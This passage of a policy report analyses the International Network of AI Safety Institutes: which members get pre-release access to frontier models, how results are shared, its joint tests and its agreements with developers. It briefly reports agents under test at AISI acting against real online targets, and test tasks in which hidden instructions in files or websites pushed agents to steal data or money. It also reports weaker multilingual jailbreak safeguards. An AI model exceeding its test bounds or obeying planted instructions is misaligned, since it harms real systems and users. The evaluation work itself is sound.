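| Strong testing team | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Testing body dates from February 2024 or earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Head of government won a promise of early access | None known | Yes | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Member of Five Eyes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
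| Testing body has no regulatory powers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Pre-release access** | **Yes** | **Yes, with gaps** | **None confirmed** | **None known** | **None known** | **None known** | **No** |

Some of these scores are debatable. CAISI gets "partly" for its team because it has few staff of its own but can borrow specialists from other agencies. France's institute has no regulatory powers, but developers that sell in France still have to comply with the AI Act. The EU gets "none confirmed" because ENISA may have received GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release.

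One piece of evidence counts against Japan's score. Thurnherr and colleagues refer in passing to British "joint pre-deployment evaluations with Japan, Singapore and the US". They do not name a model, and the Japanese institute's report a year later mentions only joint exercises with the network and describes evaluations with companies as something to explore. The phrase probably combines the Anglo-American tests with those exercises. If it is accurate, two more members, Japan and Singapore, had early access at least once, and every explanation in the table would need to be reconsidered.

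Japan and the EU both had a testing body by early 2024 but did not get early access, so starting early is not enough. Nor is Five Eyes membership, since Canada is a member and did not get early access either. A lack of regulatory powers does not explain access, because the institutes in Canada, Japan and South Korea also lack them, and the same objection would apply to most of the network. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample had been set up without the power to act on its findings, and that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Personal diplomacy explains Britain's first promise of access but not the American agreements, since no president is known to have made a similar request.

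The two remaining explanations, hosting and technical skill, each fit all seven cases if "partly" counts as yes, though France and Canada could still turn out to be exceptions for skill. The fit is weakest in the two most important cases, the United States and Britain. The American institute signed its agreements before it had much of a team, and Britain counts as a partial host because of a company whose models were only a small part of what AISI tested.

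Britain's AISI is known to have tested more models early from the two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, than from Google DeepMind. If hosting explained its access, the reverse should be true. Its known early tests include o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and at least five models from Anthropic. Gemini Ultra is the only confirmed example from Google DeepMind, which did not provide Gemini 2.5 Pro. Narayan said that AISI was receiving Google DeepMind's recent models too, so unreported tests could narrow the difference, but there would have to be many of them to reverse it.

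Canada and France are only weak evidence against the idea that hosting matters. Neither has any known early access to frontier models, but the developers they host, Cohere and Mistral, do not build frontier models. At most, these cases show that hosting a smaller AI company does not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to cooperate. It would be more useful to know whether the French institute sees Mistral's models early and the Canadian AI Safety Institute sees Cohere's. Of Canada, France and South Korea, only South Korea has a clear answer: its institute had tested no Korean model before release.

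### What so few cases can establish

Six possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. The table covers seven governments and the whole network has only ten members, so most combinations never occur. The two members with early access both belong to Five Eyes and started institutes without regulatory powers in November 2023. Any feature that they share and the others lack will appear to explain their access, even if it is irrelevant.

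Such a small comparison is better at ruling out explanations than confirming them. One country that has a feature but lacks access is enough to show that the feature does not guarantee access. Britain's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show that a government can get access without hosting the developer. Neither conclusion depends on the number of cases, but both depend on accurate records, and an unreported test by Canada's or Japan's institute would change the first.

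The causes may also work only in combination. To get access, a government might need a competent institute, a good relationship with the companies and no objection from Washington. In that case it would make no sense to attribute one percentage of Britain's access to skill and another to diplomacy, since Britain would have had no access without both.

Changes within one country over time provide better evidence than differences between countries. Between August and October 2026, AISI's age, alliances and legal powers stayed the same, and its technical skill can hardly have changed. Its access to some new models stopped when Washington objected and reportedly resumed when Washington dropped the objection. The July security incident and the early test of GPT-6 Astra complicate this comparison, but it is still good evidence that the developers' host country can block access. There is no equally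 clear test of whether the host country can obtain access.

Japan may eventually provide a test case. Its institute plans to grow to roughly the size of Britain's AISI, while Japan would still host no frontier developer. If American companies then gave it unreleased models, the case that technical skill explains access would be much stronger. If they refused a specific request from an institute of that size, skill alone would no longer convincingly explain Britain's access.

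## Is the network divided into two tiers?

The network is divided into two tiers by access to unreleased models, but its joint work is not divided the same way. The American and British institutes have tested models before release since 2024, and no other member is confirmed to have done so. Singapore has no known early access, but it has led all three of the network's published joint tests. The United States also led one of them and took no part in the latest.

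Unequal access alone would not make a two-tier network, because the members of any organisation differ in money, staff and contacts. The phrase implies something stronger, which four tests capture:

- Some members can test models before release and others cannot.
- The results of those early tests do not reach the other members, or reach them too late to be useful.
- The members with early access decide what the network works on.
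- Members do not move from one group to the other.

Access is clearly unequal, though ENISA may have received GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. The other three tests need evidence about how the network works.

### What the members promised to share

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote only that their work on testing "may include" sharing results "as appropriate". They set no deadline and did not distinguish between released and unreleased models. They used similarly tentative wording for all four of their priorities, so they were not being especially cautious about test results.

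An institute that holds company secrets or classified findings could hardly have agreed to firmer wording. But this wording gives the other members no basis for demanding a result, and it does not define what is appropriate.

Thurnherr tried to work out what information the American and British institutes should share. She first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust between institutes, add to their capacity or help them agree. If it would, she asks whether the information could include sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security.

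If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information with the whole network. If the answer to either is yes, they should hold it back for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they should decide case by case. This produces three groups:

- "No Brainers", to share by default. These include lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluating models and managing risks, testing software such as AISI's Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident.
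- A "Gray Area", to decide case by case. It covers unfinished research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed testing methods, and test results once the model is on the market.
- "High Trust" information, to withhold from the network. This means detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other company secrets, access to unreleased models, and test results before release.

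Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model can take over a simulated company network. If the finding leaked before launch, competitors would learn what the developer was about to sell, and a hostile government might pursue a line of research it had thought unpromising. After launch, the model's existence is no longer secret, so Thurnherr moves the same finding to the Gray Area. She would withhold access to unreleased models for the same reasons she would withhold early results. Sharing access is presumably riskier, since anyone who had it could produce many such findings.

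### Are the reasons for withholding good enough?

Thurnherr's worry about leaks is strongest for the models themselves. If all ten members had access, developers would have to trust the staff and computers of every one. The July 2026 incident at AISI, in which agents being tested acted against real targets online, shows that even a well-staffed institute can lose control of a test.

The worry about leaks is weaker for evaluation results. A short summary of what a model can do contains no weights and need not contain any instructions. The network also excludes China, the rival that American officials worry about most. A friendly institute with poor computer security could still leak a summary, but that would do less damage than leaking weights or instructions.

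There is more evidence for her other worry, that companies would stop trusting the two institutes. In 2023 the developers refused to give Britain their model weights, partly because other governments would then ask for the weights too. A company has even more reason to hold back if its secrets might reach ten governments, including one that can fine it.

But this applies mainly before launch. AISI published detailed results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and Anthropic still let AISI test Fable 5 before its release two months later. Sharing the same results privately with the other members could hardly have done more harm than publishing them.

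Thurnherr sees three benefits in sharing. Common standards would spare developers conflicting demands from different countries and give them less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Openness would show other governments that Britain and the United States take cross-border dangers seriously. More capable partners could also take on some of the work. The institutes can get much of this by sharing only the No Brainers, such as standards and software.

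The No Brainers cannot provide advance warning. If a new model can break into hospital networks, a ministry in Nairobi or Canberra would benefit most from knowing before launch, while its hospitals still have time to prepare. Pre-release results are therefore most valuable to the other members when sharing them is most likely to upset the developers.

How to settle this conflict depends on whose interests count. Thurnherr asks what would serve the American and British institutes, so harm to a member left without a warning matters only if it also hurts those two, through lost trust or a weaker partner. Someone weighing the interests of all ten members equally might accept a somewhat higher risk of leaks, at least to send members a brief warning about cyberattacks a few days before launch.

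Thurnherr also mentions a danger that she leaves out of her scheme. If institutes share too much and stop repeating each other's work, they may create a research "monoculture" in which everyone makes the same mistakes. This is an argument for giving more institutes access to the models themselves, not only to AISI's results.

### What has reached the other members

The other members seem to learn about early tests mainly when AISI publishes them, as it did with Mythos Preview. CAISI publishes few of its evaluations. The 2024 partnership between the two institutes fits Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies.

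The network's reports on its joint tests and its accounts of its meetings do not mention any member passing on results from an unreleased model, though confidential briefings may have happened. Fifteen months after the mission statement, the members had still not agreed on a general rule for what to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises their discussions up to February 2026, lists as an open question what evaluators should and should not share.

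The division is therefore less sharp for results than for access. The other members get some findings, but only those that AISI chooses to publish, and only after the announcement.

### Three joint tests of public models

The network has run three joint testing exercises, all of them mainly to improve methods. None of the reports mentions an unreleased model.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
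|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and languages | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed, one closed and the others with open weights |
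| Already public? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the open models, not stated for the closed one |
| American role | Joint lead | Comments on the cybersecurity part | Did not take part |

The pilot showed that institutes can easily get different results from the same model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three leading institutes gave Llama the same school mathematics problems. Singapore measured a score of 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and records and found that their software read the answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After Singapore corrected for this, its score rose to 96.2.

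On a reading test the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, partly because the American testers had spent more time refining their instructions to the model. Differences this large make it harder to share results, because a member that receives a score without the detailed method cannot tell how much of it is due to the testers' choices. Thurnherr would share the detailed method only case by case.

For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili, Malay and three other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful but then gave some of the harmful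 instructions.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also covers the cybersecurity part. Britain ran Mistral Large on two sets of tasks, one of which France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated tasks to see whether the model's hacking ability changed with the language.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents on simulated tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third kind was easy to get wrong, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

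Two other models graded the agents, and human reviewers checked the grades. The reviewers disagreed with 15 to 41 per cent of the grades, depending on the grading model and the language. The grading models usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they tended to be too lenient. An institute that relied on automatic grading could therefore think a model is safer than it is.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time to see what affected the agents' success. The choice of test mattered most, while rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. This qualifies the pilot's lesson, since small choices of method can change some results a lot and others hardly at all. The United States did not take part, but the testers used software that CAISI had written for one of the two sets of tasks.

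### Who decides what the network does

The two members with early access have held the network's formal leadership since it began. NIST announced in November 2024 that the United States would be the first chair, and Britain became coordinator in December 2025.

However, the other members can at least delay a change they dislike. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that members discussed renaming the network at their meeting in Canada in July 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed their own institutes. Some members objected and the proposal failed. Five months later the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done, though the objectors may have influenced the new wording.

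The joint tests had different leaders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. The table shows these counts alongside what is known about early access.

| Member | Known pre-release access | Joint tests led | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | None known | 3 | 3 |
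| United States | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | None known | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | None known | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | None confirmed | 0 | 1 |
| France | None known | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | No | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | None known | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | None known | 0 | 0 |

Early access has not determined who sets the agenda. If it had, the United States would be near the top of this table and Singapore near the bottom, but Singapore has contributed as much as Britain. It led the work on languages and on agents' everyday risks, wrote the guides for human reviewers and ran most of the tests in that work on its own software.

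The joint work still has a hierarchy, but the order is different. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks for the agent exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and chose how to score them. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but there is no record of it running models either, so wealth does not fully explain the division of work.

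Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have preferred these roles, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

### The 2026 guidance and three members' papers

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The network turned to writing guidance instead. By February 2026, its members had agreed on some general principles, for instance that evaluators should have a clear purpose, publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests, and consider different languages and cultures.

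The network completed its first full guidance document around the time of its July meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute, the document advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping good records. It builds on an earlier NIST document, so the United States still influences the network's methods even though it has withdrawn from the joint testing.

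Three members without known early access each wrote a paper on one of the questions left open in February:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system, meaning the product people actually use, as opposed to the model inside it.
- The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute considered what evaluators should disclose. It favours being as open as possible about the purpose and methods of a test, while withholding dangerous details such as working jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons.
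- France's institute asked what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, access or staff. It recommends working out which decision a test could change, then starting with quick tests and going deeper only if they reveal something.

These subjects suit institutes that test models after launch, because evaluators can usually examine a product more realistically once people are using it. The French advice also helps an institute with late access choose its work. Such an institute cannot influence the developer's decision to release a model, but it can still help a ministry decide whether to buy the model or a hospital decide how to use it.

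### Does work on methods make up for lack of access?

Work on methods gives the other members influence over how evaluators everywhere do their jobs. They don't need a developer's permission to do this work, and some of it depends on knowledge that the British and American institutes may lack, such as fluency in Kiswahili.

However, an institute cannot learn what a particular new model can do from good methods alone. A Korean official cannot use a guide to keeping test records to find out whether next month's model can attack a power station. Some of the guidance is also less useful without access. The chapter on getting the best performance out of a model matters most to people who can study that model without its safeguards.

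There is little evidence that the network offers the other members work on methods just to keep them busy while two governments do the important tests. The mission statement never promised access to models, so the later guidance did not replace anything the members had been given. The other members also have good reasons of their own to improve their methods, including the hope of persuading developers that they are worth working with.

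The members are therefore close to equal in writing guidance, less equal in running joint tests, and very unequal in access to developers' new models.

### Movement between the groups

Roles in the joint tests changed within months. There is no record that France, South Korea or the EU's AI Office ran models in the February 2025 exercise, but all three did in July. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) drew attention to the office's new role. Kenya at first only reviewed answers but later wrote tasks too. Japan's role shrank from joint leader to translator and reviewer.

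Access to unreleased models has changed much less. The American institute gained it in 2024, before the network's launch, when AISI already had it. No other member is known to have gained access since, unless the passing mention of joint pre-deployment tests with Japan and Singapore is accurate. Japan's institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, and South Korea has agreements with three developers, but neither is known to have received a model early as a result.

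Britain is the only member whose position has clearly changed. It lost early access to some models in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold them, and reportedly regained it in October. This shows that a member can lose its place in the upper group, but it doesn't show that a member outside that group can join it.

The division over access has so far lasted through two changes in the leadership of the network's joint tests and one change of name, but two years is too short a time to call it permanent. Several of the other members' institutes are still hiring, and an institute with six technical evaluators was never likely to be a developer's next partner.

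### Formal ranks and ranks in practice

Before the network's launch, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a proposal to divide it openly into ranks. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested three:

| Rank | Who would qualify | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established institute or similar body | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
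| Associate member | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups and use some resources, without a vote |
| Observer | Other governments, companies, universities and international bodies | Advise on particular projects |

The proposal also included a small secretariat with permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three seats that would rotate among other core members. The membership ranks were meant to let the network grow while still being able to act. China, for example, might have become an associate member or sent individual scientists as observers.

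There is no sign that the members adopted these ranks. The network still describes all ten simply as members, and it has a single coordinator instead of a secretariat with permanent seats.

The proposal for formal ranks sorted countries by how developed their institutes were, so a country could read the criteria, build up its institute and ask for promotion. The present division is in who receives unreleased models, and nobody has published criteria for that. A member that wants a model cannot know whether it needs more staff, better security, a friendlier relationship with Washington or all of these.

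Equal formal status would also not produce equal access. Under the proposal, all ten members could have been core members, with the same votes and shared resources, while only two of them tested models early. The proposal advised against giving the whole network pre-release access. It recognised that wider access would let more institutes run tests and might save companies from dealing with each one separately, but it argued that the information was too sensitive, that companies would rather choose their partners, and that Britain and the United States might not want to share their advantage.

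The last objection returns to the host-country argument. The proposal suggested that companies probably cooperate with Britain and the United States because they are located there and feel pressure from those governments, whereas the network cannot pressure anyone. Britain's early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic makes that explanation for cooperation doubtful, but the proposal is clearly right about the network, which has no authority over any company or even over its own members.

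### Three tiers, or separate deals

The events of September 2026 suggest three tiers, with the United States alone at the top, Britain below it and the other eight members at the bottom. When the White House dropped its request, The Straits Times described the change as giving American developers "greater latitude to cooperate with Britain". Britain's access thus depends partly on American tolerance, and nothing suggests the reverse.

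Three tiers describe the power to block access better than two do, but they describe the testing itself less accurately. Apart from the interruption in 2026, AISI has had early access to models from many of the same developers as CAISI, and it has far more staff to test them. The United States has also been one of the less active members in the network's joint work, even though it is in the top tier.

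Another possibility is that the network has no tiers, only separate arrangements between particular institutes and particular developers. This explains how access works, because the network has never granted or refused a member access to a model. Each company decides for itself, and their decisions differ. In early September 2026, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

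But every confirmed case of early access involves the same two members, Britain and the United States, even though several others have signed agreements with developers. If the arrangements were entirely separate, one would expect more variation: Japan might have early access to Anthropic's models, South Korea to Google DeepMind's and France to none. Something that Britain and the United States have in common, or that the others lack, seems to matter to all the companies.

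The network is therefore most accurately described as a set of separate deals that have so far produced two groups, and the American government could push Britain out of the upper one. The term "two-tier network" describes the result fairly but misleads about the cause, because the network did not create the division and cannot end it. A member that wants to test models early would gain little from asking the network. It has to persuade a developer, and perhaps the American government too.

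## How members without early access responded

Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore signed agreements with American developers between October 2025 and October 2026, but the published terms don't guarantee any institute access to an unreleased model. Japan and South Korea also obtained defender access to Anthropic's Mythos. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul complained about the US government's restrictions. Every institute could still study models that anyone can download.

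Japan and South Korea got the same model for cyber defence as American companies, about two months later. The third premise of the host-country argument, that the other members had no substitute for early access, is therefore too strong in that area. But none of the members' responses gave an institute an early look at everything a leading closed model might do.

### What the agreements promise

NIST announced in August 2024 that the American institute had signed agreements giving it access to "major new models" from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. The later agreements are mostly about sharing knowledge.

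| Parties | Date | Main terms on safety | Unreleased models in the published terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | August 2024 | Access to major new models, joint research | Yes |
| Japanese institute with Anthropic | October 2025 | Exchanging information on evaluation methods | No |
| Australian government with Anthropic | April 2026 | Technical exchanges with the Australian institute | No |
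| Japanese institute with OpenAI | May 2026 | Exploring cooperation on evaluation and cybersecurity | No |
| Singapore's media and technology regulator with Microsoft | June 2026 | Developing tests, exploring ways to get access to models | No |
| Korean institute with OpenAI | June 2026 | Sharing methods and benchmarks, tests suited to Korean | No |
| Korean science ministry with Anthropic | June 2026 | Evaluations in Korean, red-teaming of agents, cyber threats | No |
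| Singapore's digital ministry with Anthropic | October 2026 | Exchanges on testing standards and incident response | No |

Japan's first agreement, with Anthropic, is typical. According to Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on "methods for companies to evaluate" their models' capabilities and risks. Under that wording, the companies do the evaluating, while the Japanese institute learns their methods and helps look for tools and benchmarks that would also work in other countries.

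The Japan AI Safety Institute's agreement with OpenAI seven months later was more tentative. The institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) says the aim is to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity. The two sides would exchange views on safety in particular industries and continue their discussions.

In its July 2026 overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute lists three roles: supporting the government by studying evaluation methods and drafting standards, acting as a hub for Japanese work on AI safety, and helping to build international consensus. An institute with these roles can make good use of a company's advice on methods. It would need unreleased models only if it also wanted to check the company's conclusions itself, which the Japanese institute had begun to plan for by the spring.

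### South Korea's two memoranda

South Korea signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of June 2026, just after the American directive against Anthropic. The Korean institute's memorandum with OpenAI came first, on 16 June. According to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), the two would share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, and technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society.

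The science ministry pointed out that South Korea was the fourth country whose institute had an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. But unlike the American agreement, the Korean one does not provide for access to models, as far as the ministry has described it.

The Korean terms may have been incomplete. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the institute and OpenAI still planned a working-level meeting to settle the details, which is where any terms on access would appear. According to DigitalToday, the memorandum built on a wider agreement from October 2025 and on two meetings in 2026 between a vice minister and senior OpenAI staff.

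The ministry announced its memorandum with Anthropic a day later. DigitalToday reported that the memorandum covers the safety and misuse of models in Korean, red-team tests of AI agents, and the search for vulnerabilities in fields such as finance. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it would evaluate model safety in Korean with the institute. The company also offered up to 60 academic researchers access to Claude, partly for work on safety and model evaluation.

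All of this can be done with models already on the market. It is still useful because safety results can differ between English and Korean, and Anthropic's help should improve the tests. But the memoranda did not solve the problem of getting access before release, which the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, still described as unsolved months after both were signed.

### Australia, and a puzzle about Japan

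Australia published the full text of its memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026). The two sides agreed on "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of what new models can do. The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to any future arrangement.

Like Australia's memorandum, the American agreements were voluntary. The main difference is that the American institute had agreed with the companies on what they would supply and roughly when. If Anthropic had launched a model in May without telling the Australian government, it would not have broken any term of the memorandum.

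Anthropic's announcement describes more cooperation than the text the company signed. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would share its findings on new capabilities and take part in joint evaluations. It added that this "mirrors the arrangements" it had with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view.

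Read literally, this means Japan's institute had early access by March 2026. It is the second hint of such access, after Thurnherr and colleagues' brief mention of joint pre-deployment tests.

The other evidence suggests that the Japanese institute did not have early access. When Anthropic announced the Japanese agreement in October 2025, it described joint work on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. It mentioned an evaluation of one of its models only in connection with the American and British institutes. The Japanese institute's annual report, dated the same day as Anthropic's Australian announcement, described independent testing as something the institute still had to prepare for. Anthropic was probably describing three arrangements in one sentence, all of which involved information sharing but only two of which included early access.

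Australia was still setting up its institute in late May 2026, so it could not have run long-planned tests even with early access.

### Singapore asks about access

Singapore came closest to a written agreement on access. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two would look for ways to obtain frontier models for safety and security testing. According to TechNode Global, Singapore's AI Safety Institute would join them in exploring a framework for "trusted access" to such models.

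Microsoft was an odd partner for this purpose. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft does not lead in frontier models as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, but noted that it has its own models and offers many others through its cloud service, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. That service is convenient for testing models already on sale. To provide another developer's unreleased model, Microsoft would presumably need that developer's permission, so Singapore would still depend on the developer for early access.

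An earlier memorandum with OpenAI had little to do with testing. *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says the company committed more than S$300 million to applied AI, training and wider use.

In October, Singapore signed an AI cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* lists technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response among the terms. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann praising the country's "long track record of investment in model testing and evaluation". But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, told reporters at the same event that Singapore does not receive priority access to the company's unreleased models.

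This is the plainest statement from a developer about any of the eight other members, and Singapore had a better claim to early access than most. It had led all three of the network's joint tests. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and the company ranks Singapore second among 121 countries in Claude use per person. These were evidently not enough to secure early access. It is unclear whether Singapore asked for it and was refused, or whether Anthropic did not offer it.

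### Canada's look at OpenAI's protocols

Canada obtained something different through political pressure after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer from ChatGPT months earlier because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive in March 2026 and said afterwards that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would be asked to examine the company's model, CKOM reported.

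By April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Solomon, quoted in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The word presumably refers to the company's procedures for identifying dangerous users and deciding when to alert the authorities. The institute could learn things from these procedures that no test of a model would reveal, since the failure in this case lay in how people at the company handled a warning. It would still need other evidence to learn what OpenAI's next model can do.

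Still, the episode shows that a government that hosts no frontier developer can sometimes get a company to open its files. Canada had a grave reason to ask, the public was watching, and the company was anxious to show that it had changed.

### Agreements between institutes

Some members also signed agreements with each other. Australia and Canada signed a memorandum in March 2026 (Australian Government, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). The Canadian and Korean institutes signed one in July, under which they exchange information on risks, methods and tools (Canada NewsWire, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). No party to either agreement is known to have early access, so they can pool staff time and ideas but have no early results to exchange.

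Australia's agreement with Britain is more promising. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks, which AISI learns about from unreleased models. How much AISI can pass on depends on what the developers allow. A warning that the next generation of models is much better at hacking would help Australia even without a model's name or score, and AISI could perhaps give one without revealing a company's secrets.

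### How Japan got Mythos

Japan obtained defender access through its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama. On 12 May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Katayama was also talking to OpenAI. In a press conference transcript of 29 May from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026), she said of those talks that "until now, we had not had access to frontier AI".

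Katayama's remark makes most sense as a reference to the restricted models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, since anyone in Japan could buy the ordinary ones.

Anthropic extended its Glasswing programme to about 150 organisations in some 15 countries on 2 June, a week later than Bessent had promised. In another transcript (Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026), Katayama said that Tokyo and the Treasury had "for some time" agreed on Japan's inclusion and that the parties had coordinated the announcement.

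This is some of the best evidence that a host country can help a foreign government obtain access as well as block it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a date for the delivery of Anthropic's model, and the model arrived roughly on time. The timing does not prove that he arranged the access. Anthropic was expanding the programme to many countries at once and may have intended to include Japan anyway, in which case Bessent was only passing on the news.

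### Korea's route through KISA

South Korea approached the companies more directly. Its science ministry asked Anthropic to share information about vulnerabilities with the government before publishing it, and held workshops with OpenAI on sharing information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*. The ministry joined Glasswing in the June expansion through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which responds to cyberattacks.

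The Korea Times' *Korea joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing for Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reported that KISA expected to receive Mythos Preview and related tools. Industry sources expected Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom to join, though nobody had officially confirmed this. Samsung and SK hynix were investors in Anthropic.

### Why defenders did not become evaluators

In both Japan and Korea, the model went to cybersecurity staff. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to fix the flaws, as Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported, and the banks would look after their own systems. None of these reports describes either country's AI institute as taking part in the work.

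The programme was not meant for evaluating the model either. One of its uses, which The Korea Times calls "pre-release security testing", is for participants to test their own software with Mythos before releasing it.

If KISA used Mythos to test a government website and found 50 flaws, it would learn something about the model's skill, perhaps more than it would from a simulated network. To learn about the model's other risks, KISA would have to set up separate tests, and Anthropic would have to permit them.

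Japan and South Korea also got access late. UK AISI confirms that it tested Mythos Preview before deployment, but the two countries joined almost two months after the announcement, when about 50 organisations were already using the preview.

The institutes might still have learned from colleagues in their countries' cybersecurity agencies. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office is represented on the AI institute's council, and in South Korea the same ministry deals with both KISA and the AI institute. A short KISA briefing on what Mythos did well and badly would have been useful to Kim's six evaluators. There is no public sign that either country arranged this kind of sharing.

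Ten days after the expansion, the American directive cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. It did not name the preview, but ENISA reportedly lost access to it anyway, and it is unclear whether Japan and KISA kept theirs. Even before the directive, some Korean specialists objected to Glasswing mainly because of this kind of dependence. They told The Asia Business Daily that a country that only receives information depends on others for the speed and scope of its response, since Anthropic decides who hears about a flaw and when.

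### The complaint in Seoul

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and companies and civil society groups also attended, according to UK AISI. The US government had lifted the June controls by then. But Kim told MLex that the controls had unsettled the institutes, and that delegates in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again.

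They were asking for advance notice, a much smaller request than access to models. If Washington had told Seoul about the directive three days in advance, KISA could have finished its most urgent scans and the Korean institute could have saved the results of any tests it was running on Fable 5. But the American government had reasons to refuse. A warning to nine foreign partners might leak, and foreign users could then use a model heavily just before losing it.

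The public account of the complaint comes from *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), which relies on one official, who did not speak for the other delegations. This makes it hard to tell how many members joined the complaint, or whether they included Britain, whose institute had very probably lost access too.

It had no known result. Two months later the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI, and the public learned of the request from a newspaper. American officials may have warned some institutes privately, but there is no report that they did.

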